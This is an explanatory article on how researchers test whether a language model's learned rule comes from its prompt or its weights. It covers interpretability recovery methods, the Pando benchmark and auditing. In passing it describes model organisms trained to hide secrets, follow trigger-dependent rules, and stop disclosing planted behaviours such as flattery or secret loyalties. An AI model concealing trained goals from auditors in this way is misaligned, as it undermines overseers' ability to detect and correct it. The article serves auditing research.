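# Testing whether a language model's learned rule comes from its prompt or its weights

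## Rules in the prompt and rules in the weights

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each word or word fragment in its vocabulary is to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by repeating this step, one word or fragment at a time. The output depends on the context and the weights. The context is the text the model receives when it runs, including instructions, examples and the question. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the network, often billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model runs.

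A model can follow a rule because the rule is in its context or because training stored it in the weights. An observer who sees only the answers often cannot tell which. The difference hardly matters to most users, but it matters a great deal to researchers who build methods for finding out what a model learned in training. A method meant to recover a rule from the weights may instead have gotten it from the context, from something the model wrote, or from knowledge built into the method.

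### A used-car rule in three versions

Suppose a model that gives advice on buying cars reads a description of a car and answers yes if the car is used and no if it is new, regardless of the other details. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, trained this rule and hundreds of others into copies of a small language model to test methods that look inside models. Their descriptions have ten fields: brand, year, colour, horsepower, drivetrain, fuel economy, seats, interior, condition and price. One describes a white 2016 BMW with 450 horsepower, all-wheel drive, 17 miles per gallon, eight seats and a cloth interior, used, at $37,259. The right answer under the rule is yes because the car is used.

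The plainest way to get this behaviour is to write the rule down. The context might read:

> Recommend a car only if it is used. The car is a used white 2016 BMW with eight seats and a cloth interior, and it costs $37,259. Should I buy it, yes or no?

Any capable chat model will answer yes, though nobody trained it on this rule. If the opening sentence says "new" instead of "used", the model will answer no, even though its weights haven't changed.

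The context can also leave the rule unstated and show it at work:

> Black 2011 Toyota, used, $9,400: yes. White 2022 BMW, new, $61,000: no. Black 2019 BMW, used, $33,500: yes. White 2023 Toyota, new, $38,000: no. White 2016 BMW, used, $37,259:

Now the model has to infer the rule from the examples, which researchers call in-context learning. The examples fit "yes if used", "yes if built before 2020" and "yes if black" equally well, but the colour rule gives the wrong answer for the white BMW. More examples help, but they can still leave the rule ambiguous. Suppose the context lists ten cars whose features vary randomly and independently, about half of them used. The chance that some other one-field rule also fits all ten answers is still roughly one in ten, mostly because a numeric field such as price allows so many cut-off points.

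When the rule is in the weights, the context need hold only the car:

> A white 2016 BMW, used, eight seats, cloth interior, $37,259. Purchase recommendation, yes or no:

An ordinary model could answer yes or no here. The trained model answers yes, and would answer no if the same car were new, because someone trained it on many descriptions paired with the right answers. The description includes the word "used", but nothing in the text indicates that this word decides the answer.

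An in-context rule is one that the context states or illustrates. A parametric rule is one that the model follows because training stored it in the weights, with nothing in the context that reveals it. A tester can easily break that last condition by accident, for example by putting a few solved examples in the prompt out of habit when testing the trained car model. The rule is then in both the prompt and the weights, and the test can no longer show where a method found it.

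*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) calls fine-tuning and in-context learning "fundamental learning modes", and a model can receive the same information through either. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) gave models controlled portions of the same datasets, either in context or through training, to compare what the models could then do with them.

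### Finetuning and activations

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text. Finetuning is further training of that model on a chosen dataset, here the cars with their answers. For each batch of examples, the training program computes the probability the model gives the correct answers, then slightly changes each of the model's adjustable numbers to raise that probability. After thousands of these steps, the model gets most of the answers right. The model before finetuning is called the base model, and the finetuned model, whose rule somebody wants to recover, is called the target model.

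Adjusting billions of numbers takes a lot of computing resources, so researchers often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on. Most of a network's weights are stored in matrices, or large tables of numbers. For a matrix W with d rows and d columns, LoRA learns two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and d columns, and the model uses W + BA in place of W (up to a constant factor on BA). With d = 2,000 and r = 8, the add-on has 32,000 numbers, compared with four million in W. A rule learned this way is still in the weights, because BA stays fixed while the model runs and does not appear in the context.

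Activations are the internal values that the network computes, layer by layer, as it processes a text. Unlike weights, they change with every input. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, point out that activations hold rich information about a model's computations but are raw numbers that people can't readily interpret. An activation is a function h(x, θ) of both the context x and the weights θ, which causes most of the trouble with recovery methods. The activations for the BMW presumably contain the fact that the car is used, which comes from x. If the training worked, some of them also reflect that being used decides the answer, which comes from θ. The numbers themselves don't show which information came from which source.

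### What a recovery method claims

A recovery method is meant to report what a model learned in training. For the car model, it should return something like "yes if the car is used", and it should do so because the target model learned that rule. Anyone with the answer key can check whether the answer is right, but showing where it came from takes much more care.

Auditors of AI systems have the strongest reason to want such methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. The behaviours in its test set include flattery, secret geopolitical loyalties and opposition to AI regulation. Even if an auditor reads a model's prompt and finds no instructions for such behaviour, the model may have learned it in its weights.

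Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs. With the car model, an auditor might submit a hundred descriptions and look for a pattern in the answers, or prefill the model's reply with "yes, because" and let the model finish the sentence. White-box methods also use activations, gradients or weights. A gradient measures how much the model's preference for yes over no would shift if the numbers representing one piece of the input changed slightly. An auditor can compute one for each field and see whether condition stands out. Other white-box tools pass the activations to a second language model, called a verbalizer, which describes them in words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on varied tasks so that people can ask them open-ended questions about another model's activations.

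White-box methods need special access to a model, which black-box methods don't. The usual argument for using them anyway is that a model's words may be a poor guide to its computation. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which discusses the plans of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey (2026) worries that reading outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic already uses white-box tools on models bound for release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, used their tool, which translates activations into text, in the pre-deployment audit of Claude Opus 4.6. People who rely on such translations when deciding whether to release a model need to know what the translations describe.

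Karvonen and colleagues claim that their oracle can recover knowledge that is in a model's weights only and "never present in the input text". Finetuning taught some of their target models to play a guessing game, in which the model hints at a secret word but never says it. The oracle receives activations from a prompt that does not contain the word and has to name it. Another of their test models has its secret in the prompt, as an instruction written in base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. Finetuning taught this model to decode the instruction and follow it without revealing it. Karvonen and colleagues note that this model receives its secret in context. Extracting that secret may be useful, but it cannot show that a method recovers rules from weights.

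Checking a recovery claim also requires a model whose learned rule is already known, and ordinary commercial models don't come with that information. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known property. Hubinger, Schiefer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* for using them in alignment research, partly to test which techniques detect deception that researchers have trained into a model. The car model is a harmless model organism.

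### How the answer can leak in

Zhong and colleagues decided against putting the test rule in the prompt instead of training it into the model. Prompting would have given an equally exact answer key and let one model serve for any number of rules, but a method could then have read the rule instead of recovering a learned policy (the model's way of deciding). This objection seems hard to get around. When the context contains "Recommend a car only if it is used", the activations carry information about that sentence, and a tool that turns activations into text can produce the right rule without having found anything that training put there.

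Moving the rule into the weights removes the sentence that states it from the prompt. This does not make the test valid, because other forms of leakage remain possible. Leakage is any route by which a method gets the right answer without recovering it from what the target model learned.

The input text is still one of them. A leftover instruction would be enough, and even the car description might be. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how this happens through text inversion, in which a tool reconstructs the surrounding text from an activation and answers from the reconstruction alone. For the BMW prompt, the reconstruction would describe a used white BMW with a cloth interior and a price. If the tool then mentions the car's condition, it is correctly reporting part of the prompt, but a generous grader may mistake that for the rule. Even a random guess among the ten fields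 would be right a tenth of the time. Verbalizers may be rather prone to text inversion because their developers often train them to read text out of activations. For example, Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle partly by having it predict the words just before or just after the ones whose activations it received.

The answer can also come from the model's own statements. If an auditor asks the car model why it approved the BMW and it replies that the car is used, the auditor doesn't need to examine the model's internals. Many of the test models that Sheshadri and colleagues built readily disclosed their planted behaviours under direct questioning until further training taught them not to. Zhong and colleagues use the term "elicitation confounder" for the mistake of crediting a white-box method with an answer that questioning the model would also have given. This mistake undermines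 the claim that the white-box method added something, but it doesn't matter to an auditor who only wants to know the rule. Whatever the model writes also joins the context for the words that follow, so once the model has stated its rule, the rule is in the input text as well.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) use a stricter standard, calling information privileged when one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by black-box means such as prompting. Taken literally, this standard excludes the used-car rule, since anyone can work the rule out from enough yes-or-no answers. A fair comparison therefore has to limit the queries, and Zhong and colleagues give every method the same ten answers to start from.

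The verbalizer, the tool that does the interpreting, is itself a language model with knowledge about the world, and Li and colleagues ask whether its descriptions reflect what the target model knows or what the verbalizer knows. For example, a verbalizer asked which country a person called Alice comes from may recover only the input text and answer from its own knowledge of Alice. Similarly, most chat models, asked what a car-buying assistant probably cares about, will mention price and condition without having seen the assistant. Training can cause a more direct problem. If developers train a verbalizer on the same cars and answers as the target model, it learns the rule and may then give the right answer whatever activations it receives.

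Mistaking the topic of the training for the rule is a separate error, and it can happen without a leak. Suppose a method correctly reports that the target model learned to give advice on buying cars. That information may have come from the weights, but it doesn't identify the rule, because a model that approves only used cars and a model that approves only new ones share the same topic and disagree about every car. Karvonen and colleagues counted identifying the topic as a success in one of their tests, in which the oracle had to name the domain, such as risky finance, where a model had been finetuned to give bad advice. That is reasonable to measure as long as nobody reads it as recovery of a rule.

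## How models use the two kinds of rule differently

A model can approve the same cars whether it got the used-car rule from its prompt or from training, but it doesn't apply the rule in the same way. Depending on the source, it may judge unusual cars differently, respond differently to a prompt that contradicts the rule, and have different activations. A tester can use some of these differences to work out which source the model used for an answer.

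### Rules and exemplars

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, tested whether models generalise by rule or by resemblance. A rule-based learner classifies items by the fewest features that separate the classes. An exemplar-based learner compares a new item with the examples it has seen, using all their features. The two usually give the same answers, so the team needed a special test to tell them apart. They adapted one from *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) by Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths.

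The test, called partial exposure, can be illustrated with cars. A learner sees a new black car (no), a new white car (no) and a used white car (yes), then has to judge an unseen combination, a used black car. A rule-based learner notices that white cars fall in both classes, concludes that only condition matters, and answers yes. An exemplar-based learner compares the used black car with the cars it has seen. The used black car shares its condition with a car labelled yes and its colour with a car labelled no, so the learner gives each answer about equally often. The new white car doesn't affect the choice because it shares neither feature with the used black car. People typically follow the rule, according to Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths.

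Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on artificial items made of 64 numbers, 32 for each feature. To test learning from weights, they kept every item's label fixed throughout training and filled the context with uninformative examples. On the held-out combination, the model's answers were entirely rule-based. To test learning from context, they first trained a model on sequences whose labels changed at random, so it had to read the labels from the context. They then showed it the three combinations in the context. This model split its answers evenly between the two labels, as an exemplar-based learner would. The sequences also included items with a third label, so that random guessing would have looked different from an even split.

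Language models behaved differently. The team gave a model with 70 billion parameters the same test in words, with colours and shapes as features and nonsense words as labels. The model favoured colour when neither feature was more predictive, so the team used that preference as the baseline. When the examples made either feature more predictive, the model relied on that feature more than the baseline would suggest, so its in-context learning was partly rule-based. A model with 7 billion parameters was less rule-based, and one with 1 billion was effectively exemplar-based. The small transformers also became rule-based in context once their training sequences required it. The 2022 contrast therefore seems to depend on scale and training data, and it is probably weaker in today's models. The researchers did not test learning from weights in the language models, which would have required retraining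 them.

When a prompt contains solved examples, a model may answer new cases by their resemblance to those examples. If it does, a method that reports the rule "yes if used" has described a rule the model isn't using.

### When a model relies on its context

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, asked when a model uses its context at all. (This is a different team, despite the shared surname.) Their theory, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, describes an idealised model that combines two predictors:

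f(x̃) = α(x̃) · g(x) + (1 − α(x̃)) · h(x̃)

Here x is the question, and x̃ is the question together with the labelled examples in its context. The in-weight predictor g uses only x and keeps a separate record of past answers for each question. The in-context predictor h averages only the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the question. The gate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each predictor and can vary by input.

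Which predictor deserves to win depends on how often training included the question and how many misleading labels the context contains. The theory's formulas give a feel for the sizes. Suppose there are two possible answers, eight examples in the context and no errors in the training labels. Measure each predictor's loss as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer. (The figures below use ε = 0.001, the small probability that h reserves for each answer, and B = 1, which limits how sharply h can favour similar examples.)

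- If all eight labels in the context are right, h has a loss of about 0.001, and g needs roughly 500 training examples of the same question to match it.
- If one label is wrong, h cannot get below about 0.02, and g does better after 25 examples.
- If all eight are wrong, h has a loss of about 6.9. A coin flip has 0.7, so g wins with no training at all.

A gate trained by gradient descent approaches the right choice of predictor for each input, because training shows which one has done better. In-context learning should therefore appear when training contains many rare items that the context explains, and fade as the model sees those items more often. The team tested this on small transformers with between 64 and about a million training examples. At test time they shifted all the labels by one class, so that a memorised answer was wrong but a relevant context still gave the right one. As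 the training data grew, the transformers lost the ability to use context, sooner for common classes than for rare ones. The transformers kept this ability when the inputs were noisy enough to make memorising unreliable.

The same thing happened to a degree in a real language model. Chan, Chen and colleagues finetuned Gemini Nano 1, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters, on eight questions about where people live, one of which taught it that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then gave the finetuned and base models a prompt saying that Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg, an invented city, and asked where she lives. The base model always answered with the city in the prompt, while the finetuned one sometimes gave the memorised city. Even when it didn't, it gave that city a higher probability than the base model did.

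The theory's in-weight predictor is a lookup table, which couldn't classify a used black car it hadn't seen. The 2022 transformers did this from their weights, so the theory explains which source a model will rely on better than it explains how a rule in the weights generalises. It also suggests that one model can use its context for some inputs and its weights for others, so a check on one prompt doesn't show which source the model uses for other prompts.

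### Prompting and finetuning on the same data

Several groups have compared how one model learns from the same examples in its prompt and through finetuning. Lampinen and Chaudhry mostly found in-context learning better. In one test, they finetuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on 3,600 short descriptions of invented celebrities. For some of these people, the name always came before the description, as with Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". The test gave the description and asked the model to choose the right name from four options. Guessing would score 25%, but the finetuned model scored close to zero because it consistently chose names that had appeared at the end of training sentences. When given the whole dataset in its prompt instead, the model scored close to 100%.

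The gap was smaller for comparisons between nonsense creatures ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). In a larger web of linked facts about 110 categories, finetuning alone managed some reversals, perhaps because other facts supported the same conclusion. When the training data included only one fact about a category, the context helped very little either. The researchers also gave a model the dataset in context, had it write out inferences, and added these to the finetuning data. Finetuning then often did as well as in-context learning or better.

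Ghosh, Das and colleagues found nearly the opposite in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They taught 18 open models artificial languages by showing them between 1 and 1,024 strings of symbols generated by a fixed grammar. Raw probabilities from a prompted model and a finetuned one are hard to compare, so they tested whether each model gave valid strings a higher probability than slightly corrupted ones. Finetuning usually did better than prompting on new strings from the same language. The two methods performed equally on strings from a different language, and neither did well unless that language was close to the original. The prompted and finetuned versions of a model ranked strings similarly when they had only partly learned the language, but less similarly as they improved.

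Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, found that prompted and fine-tuned versions of a model were equally accurate but made different mistakes. They taught Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, to sort pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99 into two classes, Baz and Rud, separated by a straight line. Both versions received the same examples in the same order, up to 200 per class, and learned at about the same speed. The prompted model tended to sort pairs by which number was larger, even when the true line lay at another angle. When the examples alternated strictly between the classes, it put every pair in the first class, including pairs that its prompt had labelled as the second.

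These results conflict less than they appear to. Ghosh and Confavreux and their colleagues mostly tested new items of the kind the model had trained on, where finetuning does well. Lampinen and Chaudhry asked models to reverse a fact or combine it with another, which finetuning handles badly unless the training data already contains such inferences. The choice of model probably matters too. Ghosh and colleagues found that in-context ability varied widely among their models, which had at most 13 billion parameters, while Lampinen and Chaudhry used a single commercial model. Some older comparisons were unfair, for example because they finetuned for only one pass through the data.

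Applying the used-car rule resembles the tasks on which finetuning does well, since every new car is another item of the same kind. Stating the rule in words is a different task, and a model that makes good decisions about cars may still be unable to do it.

### What happens inside the model

Models that are equally accurate can work differently inside. When Confavreux and colleagues compared the activations for all 10,000 number pairs, they found that the finetuned model's activations formed two opposite clusters by the middle layers, one for each class. The prompted model's activations still varied between individual pairs through all its layers. LoRA weakened the clustering but did not remove it. If the car model works similarly, "yes" may be quite easy to read from its middle layers with a tool, and "because it is used" may be harder.

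A rule in the prompt is also contained in particular words, so researchers can stop those words from affecting the answer. Transformers move information between word positions only through attention. Attention updates each position i with a sum of terms a(i,s) · v(s), one for each earlier position s, where v(s) is the value at s and a(i,s) is its weight. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination*, subtracted only the terms that came from the rule's words.

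Researchers tested this on three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, using rules such as "answer in JSON" (a structured data format). When the models had always obeyed a format rule, removing its terms cut compliance from 100% to under 5%. At the words where a rule mattered most, removing its contribution changed 77% to 84% of the models' choices, compared with 17% to 32% for removing the contribution of other text in the prompt.

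Rules implied by solved examples work similarly. Chen and colleagues gave the models labelled film reviews or questions and swapped which label went with which class. The models followed the swapped labels in 79% to 85% of cases for the reviews and 66% to 73% for the questions, which had six classes. When the researchers broke the pairing between examples and labels, the models followed the swapped scheme about as rarely as they did with no examples. Almost all of the effect passed through the labels. Substituting what the model drew from the label positions reproduced 91% to 99% of the effect, compared with 2% to 11% for the text of the examples.

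Chen and colleagues also found that a model can represent a rule internally without following it. When the model failed to follow an explicit rule, multiplying the rule's contribution by sixteen didn't correct its choices. A tool could therefore detect a rule in the activations even if that rule has no influence on the answer.

A parametric rule is stored in the model's weights, so the prompt contains no words stating the rule that could be removed. Removing the contribution of "used" from a car description would also disrupt the trained car model, but only because the model would lose a fact about the car.

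### Rules that no document states

Weights can also hold a rule that no single training document contains. Inferring such a rule is one form of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model uses information from training that isn't in its prompt. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with most benchmarks, which put everything the model needs in the prompt.

The idea goes back to Berglund and colleagues (2023), who finetuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German. When prompted as Pangolin, the model replied in German. In later work, models trained only on the distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities could then name the real city. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists stranger cases. Models finetuned on insecure code could report that their code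 was insecure, and a model trained to give nineteenth-century bird names began to act as though it lived in that century. Anyone planting a rule for a test must also choose between training on descriptions of a behaviour, as with Pangolin, and training on examples of it, as with the insecure code.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that the mechanism is often simple. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, with a LoRA add-on to a single layer. They then recorded what the add-on contributed at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all 40 contributions lay along the same line, so the add-on was pushing the activations in much the same direction whatever the text. In a model trained to choose safe options over risky ones, that direction corresponded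 to words such as "cautious" and "reductions".

They then replaced LoRA with a steering vector, a single fixed vector that they trained and added to the model's activations. For the cities, they added it only where the code name appeared. The steering vector produced the same kind of reasoning. They suggest that the base model already has a representation of the concept, such as caution or Tokyo, and that training only finds and strengthens it. This might also explain why finetuning failed on the reversed celebrities, since the base model had no existing concept of Daphne Barrington.

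Wang and colleagues also trained vectors to make a model take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. These worked almost perfectly on new examples of the trained type, even though a fixed vector seems a poor way to store a rule that depends on the input, such as "yes if used, no if new". Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes which earlier words the model attends to, so that it picks up the trigger when there is one. However, the model was poor at reporting that it had a trigger. It is not yet known whether a rule like the used-car one would take this form.

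Training can also store rules that nobody intended. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization or Hallucination?*, taught five models where invented people live and, for a fifth of those people, what language they speak. The models then ranked ten candidate answers for each of the other people. With real pairings such as Paris and French, the right answer had an average rank between 0.00 and 0.13, where 0 is the top. The models also learned arbitrary pairings, such as country and programming language, but less reliably. For these, the right answer's average rank was mostly below 2, compared with 4.5 for guessing.

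Huang and colleagues trace both results to gradient descent. A one-layer transformer learned the inference when its output and value matrices were separate, but not when the researchers merged them into one. With separate matrices, training favours a product of the two with a small nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values, which roughly measures how many independent patterns it stores). In effect, this encourages the network to store things that occur together as one pattern, whether or not one causes the other. If the used cars in a finetuning set happen to be cheap, the model may well learn something about price too, and a method that reports this would be right even though it contradicts the answer key.

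### Finding which source an answer used

Suppose a model approves used cars and rejects new ones when the prompt contains extra text, such as an introduction, a few solved examples or a product code. A tester can find where the rule came from by changing that text and swapping the model. Each check needs a batch of cars, half of them used, because a model that guesses will get a single car right half the time but has only about a one in a million chance of getting 20 right in a row.

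The simplest check is to remove the extra text and leave only the car and the question. If the model still follows the rule, the rule is in its weights. If it stops, the extra text was necessary, but it may have supplied only a familiar format. The next check is to replace the extra text with random text of the same length and layout, such as solved examples with shuffled answers. If this restores the behaviour, the model needed only the format.

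In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison into a score for models finetuned with solved examples in the context of every training item. Their in-weights probe measures how similar the model's answers with random examples are to its answers with none, averaged over many questions. Their in-context probe adds a paraphrase of the question, with its right answer, to some random examples. It measures how closely the output matches the answers in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the question. During training with random examples, the in-weights score rose and the in-context score fell steadily. When the examples always resembled the question, the in-weights score stayed lower and the models became more prone to copying answers blindly. Mixing the two kinds of example preserved both abilities.

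Neither score is enough to show whether a rule comes from the prompt or the weights. A model that ignores its context and always answers yes would get a perfect in-weights score, because that score doesn't depend on whether the answers are right. A model whose weights already encode the right answer can also do well on the in-context probe, since the context contains the same answer. An answer can show which source the model used only when the prompt and the weights lead to different answers.

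A tester can contradict the trained rule in the prompt, for example by adding "Recommend a car only if it is new." A model that still approves used cars is relying on its weights, but one that switches may still have the trained rule in its weights, because context can override them. Berczi, Kim and colleagues demonstrated this in a post on the forum LessWrong. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless biographical facts about Hitler until it answered as him, then filled the prompt with answers typical of an ordinary AI assistant. After two passes through the training data, this undid 68% of the damage to the model's answers on unrelated questions, but after five passes it undid only 14%. The persona was in the weights both times, but a tester who looked only at the effect of contradiction might have missed it at the earlier stage. A few contradicting answers strengthened the persona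 at first, perhaps because their question-and-answer format resembled the training data. It is safer to try several amounts of contradiction and record how the probability of each answer shifts.

The last check is to run the same prompts on the base model. If it follows the rule too, finetuning may have had nothing to do with it. Berczi and colleagues produced the Hitler persona in Llama 3.3 70B with no finetuning at all, and about six facts in the prompt were enough to bring it out half the time. Running both models with and without the extra text gives a distinct pattern for each possibility:

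| Where the rule is | Base model, car only | Base model, full prompt | Target model, car only | Target model, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the prompt only | no | follows | no | follows |
| In the finetuned weights only | no | no | follows | follows |
| In both | no | follows | follows | follows |
| In the base model already | follows | follows | follows | follows |
| In the finetuned weights, with a cue in the prompt | no | no | no | follows |

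The last row is the mixed case, where removing the context can be misleading. Suppose a car model applies its rule only when the prompt contains a certain product code. Removing the code stops the behaviour, as it would if the rule were in the prompt. But the base model does nothing special when it sees the code, so the code only triggers the rule, which is stored in the weights.

Contradicting a rule also works differently when the rule depends on a cue. Berczi and colleagues trained another version of GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona only when the prompt contained certain tags. Answers that contradicted the persona cut the share of responses in its identity from 60% to zero when they included the tags, but raised it to 72% when they didn't. A tester who contradicts such a rule without including its cue could wrongly conclude that the rule is unusually robust.

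One kind of prompt rule produces the same pattern as a cue that switches on a rule stored in the weights. Karvonen and colleagues' base64 model, for example, needs both its prompt and its finetuned weights to behave as it does, even though the secret is in the prompt. A tester can tell the two cases apart by changing the text. If the tester encodes a different instruction and the model follows it, the rule came from the prompt. Changing a cue, such as a product code, would either stop it from working or switch on another rule already stored in training.

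## Putting a rule into the weights and checking that it is there

Testing a recovery method requires a model that holds a known rule in its weights and nowhere else. Finetuning a model until it gives the right answers is fairly easy, but it is harder to make sure that it learned the intended rule rather than a quirk of the training data, and that the base model didn't already follow the rule.

### How Pando plants its rules

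Each model in Pando, the benchmark by Zhong and colleagues that supplied the used-car rule, decides whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy. Each description has ten named fields. Five have two possible values, such as new or used, and five are whole numbers, such as price.

Each model gets its own rule, a decision tree, which is a branching set of questions about the fields that ends in yes or no. A tree's depth is the number of questions on the way to an answer. "Yes if used" has depth one. A depth-two rule might approve used cars under $52,500 and new cars over $52,500. Pando's trees have depths from one to four, and a program picks the fields and final answers at random, so a rule is as likely to favour new cars as used ones and is hard to guess from general knowledge about cars. Zhong and colleagues also split numeric fields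 near the middle of their range and keep the share of yes answers between 40% and 60%, so a model can't score well by always giving the same answer.

Each rule is supposed to depend on as many fields as its tree is deep. Anyone copying the design should check this, because assigning the final answers at random can make a field irrelevant. For example, a tree that splits cars by condition and then, in both branches, by whether they cost more than $52,500 has four endpoints, or leaves. Two leaves can be labelled yes and two no in six ways, and in four of these the answer depends on only one field. If both used-car leaves are yes and both new-car leaves are no, the price makes no difference. A method that reported "yes if used" would lose marks for leaving out the price, although it had described the model's behaviour exactly.

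Zhong and colleagues trained each model with LoRA on 100,000 examples. The ten fields allow about 16 trillion different cars, so a model can't do well on new cars just by memorizing the ones in training. The examples use about 1,000 sentence patterns and roughly 600 ways of asking for the decision, including "Pull the trigger? (yes/no)" and "Sign the papers?". With only one pattern, the model might tie the rule to a position in the sentence. The test uses a different pattern, and the researchers searched the training patterns to confirm that it wasn't among them.

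A model must then answer at least 95% of 2,000 new descriptions correctly in the test format. Zhong and colleagues discard any model that fails and train a replacement from a different random seed. Between 88% and 92% of models pass. The threshold suits these rules quite well because a tree of depth four has 16 leaves, each covering about 6% of descriptions, so a model that gets one whole leaf wrong will usually fail.

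The check can miss small errors in the learned rule. Suppose the planted rule is "yes if built before 2013" but the model's actual cut-off is 2012. The years run from 2000 to 2025, so the model is wrong about one year in 26, or 4% of cars, and still passes the check. A method that correctly reports the model's cut-off as 2012 would then be marked wrong, because the answer key gives 2013. This is a good reason to compare a method's predictions with the model's own answers, as Zhong and colleagues do, and not only with the planted rule.

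The full set has 720 models, with 20 for each combination of four depths, three decisions and three kinds of training in how to explain an answer. With so many rules, one lucky guess can't decide the result. All are versions of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters that trains quickly and works with existing interpretability tools.

These choices make Pando less realistic. Its descriptions name every field, while a real hidden behaviour might depend on something the text only implies, such as how experienced the user seems. Real behaviours are rarely checklists with exact cut-offs, and few developers would finetune a model on 100,000 clean examples of a single decision. Gemma 2 2B is also tiny by current standards. Zhong and colleagues claim only that the trained network's answers match those of a decision tree, not that the network contains one. They argue that failure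 in this setting is still informative, because a method that can't handle simple, labelled rules is unlikely to manage a real audit. That seems reasonable, though a method that depends on concepts only larger models represent could fail here and still work in a real audit.

### Reciting a rule and using it

Training a model on the sentence "Recommend a car only if it is used" would take much less compute than training it on 100,000 cars, but the model may learn the sentence without learning to apply it.

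Saka (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, compared training on a rule's wording with training on the behaviour it describes. Each test, which Saka calls a game, hid one of 24 rules for labelling triples of whole numbers yes or no. To teach the wording, Saka trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on the sentence stating the rule, repeated 20 times. To teach the behaviour, Saka first had the model label new triples with the rule in its prompt, then trained it to give the same labels without the rule. Both kinds of training adjusted the same part of the weights.

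Saka's measure of success was AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which shows how well a model's scores separate yes cases from no cases. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen yes case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen no case, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ · P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of a yes case, such as the probability the model gives to "yes", and s⁻ is the score of a no case. Suppose the car model gives three used cars probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two new cars probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. The used car has the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs of a used and a new car, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, perfect separation gives 1, and a model that has the rule backwards gets 0.

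| What Saka trained the model on | Games | AUROC after training | AUROC with the rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule's wording | 30 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| The model's own labels | 20 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Correct labels | 20 | 0.97 | 0.88 |

After training on the wording, the model could recite the rule perfectly, but it sorted new triples no better than chance. Adding the evidence for the rule to the training text didn't help. Training on behaviour worked nearly as well as putting the rule in the prompt. The 0.50 and 0.86 scores come from different sets of games, but the gap is far too large to be explained by that difference. In a larger run with 100 games and a LoRA adapter, the model trained on behaviour scored 0.83, compared with 0.84 when the rule was in the prompt.

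Saka suggests that repeating a sentence mainly teaches the output layers to produce it, and this can also worsen performance on other tasks. After similar training on 30 facts, a four-billion-parameter model's score on a set of school maths problems fell from 86.5% to 48.5%, mostly because it stopped marking its final answers in the required format. Behaviour training changed the eight-billion-parameter model's maths score by at most 1.5 points.

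Repeating one sentence is an extreme way to teach a rule in words. Richer descriptions can affect behaviour, as the German-speaking Pangolin chatbot showed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes an intermediate case. Researchers finetuned a model on descriptions of invented personas, including Axolotl, which favours words that begin with a vowel. They then trained this model and an ordinary one on rounds of examples of Axolotl's style. The model that had seen the descriptions needed four rounds to reach a level that took the ordinary model seven, so the descriptions had changed the weights in a way that made the behaviour easier to learn.

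Models also fail to apply rules that are in their prompts. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports a test in which Llama 3.1 70B had to say whether every number in a sequence was positive. Telling it to scan from left to right and switch its answer at the first counterexample helped with short and medium sequences, but its accuracy still collapsed on long ones.

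A model that can only recite its rule is a poor test case for recovery methods. A method might extract the memorised sentence and score perfectly, even though the sentence has no effect on the model's decisions. The check should therefore test behaviour, and measure accuracy as well as AUROC. A model that gives every used car a probability of 0.9 and every new car 0.7 has a perfect AUROC but approves them all, so Pando's 95% filter would exclude it.

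### Checks to run before a recovery method

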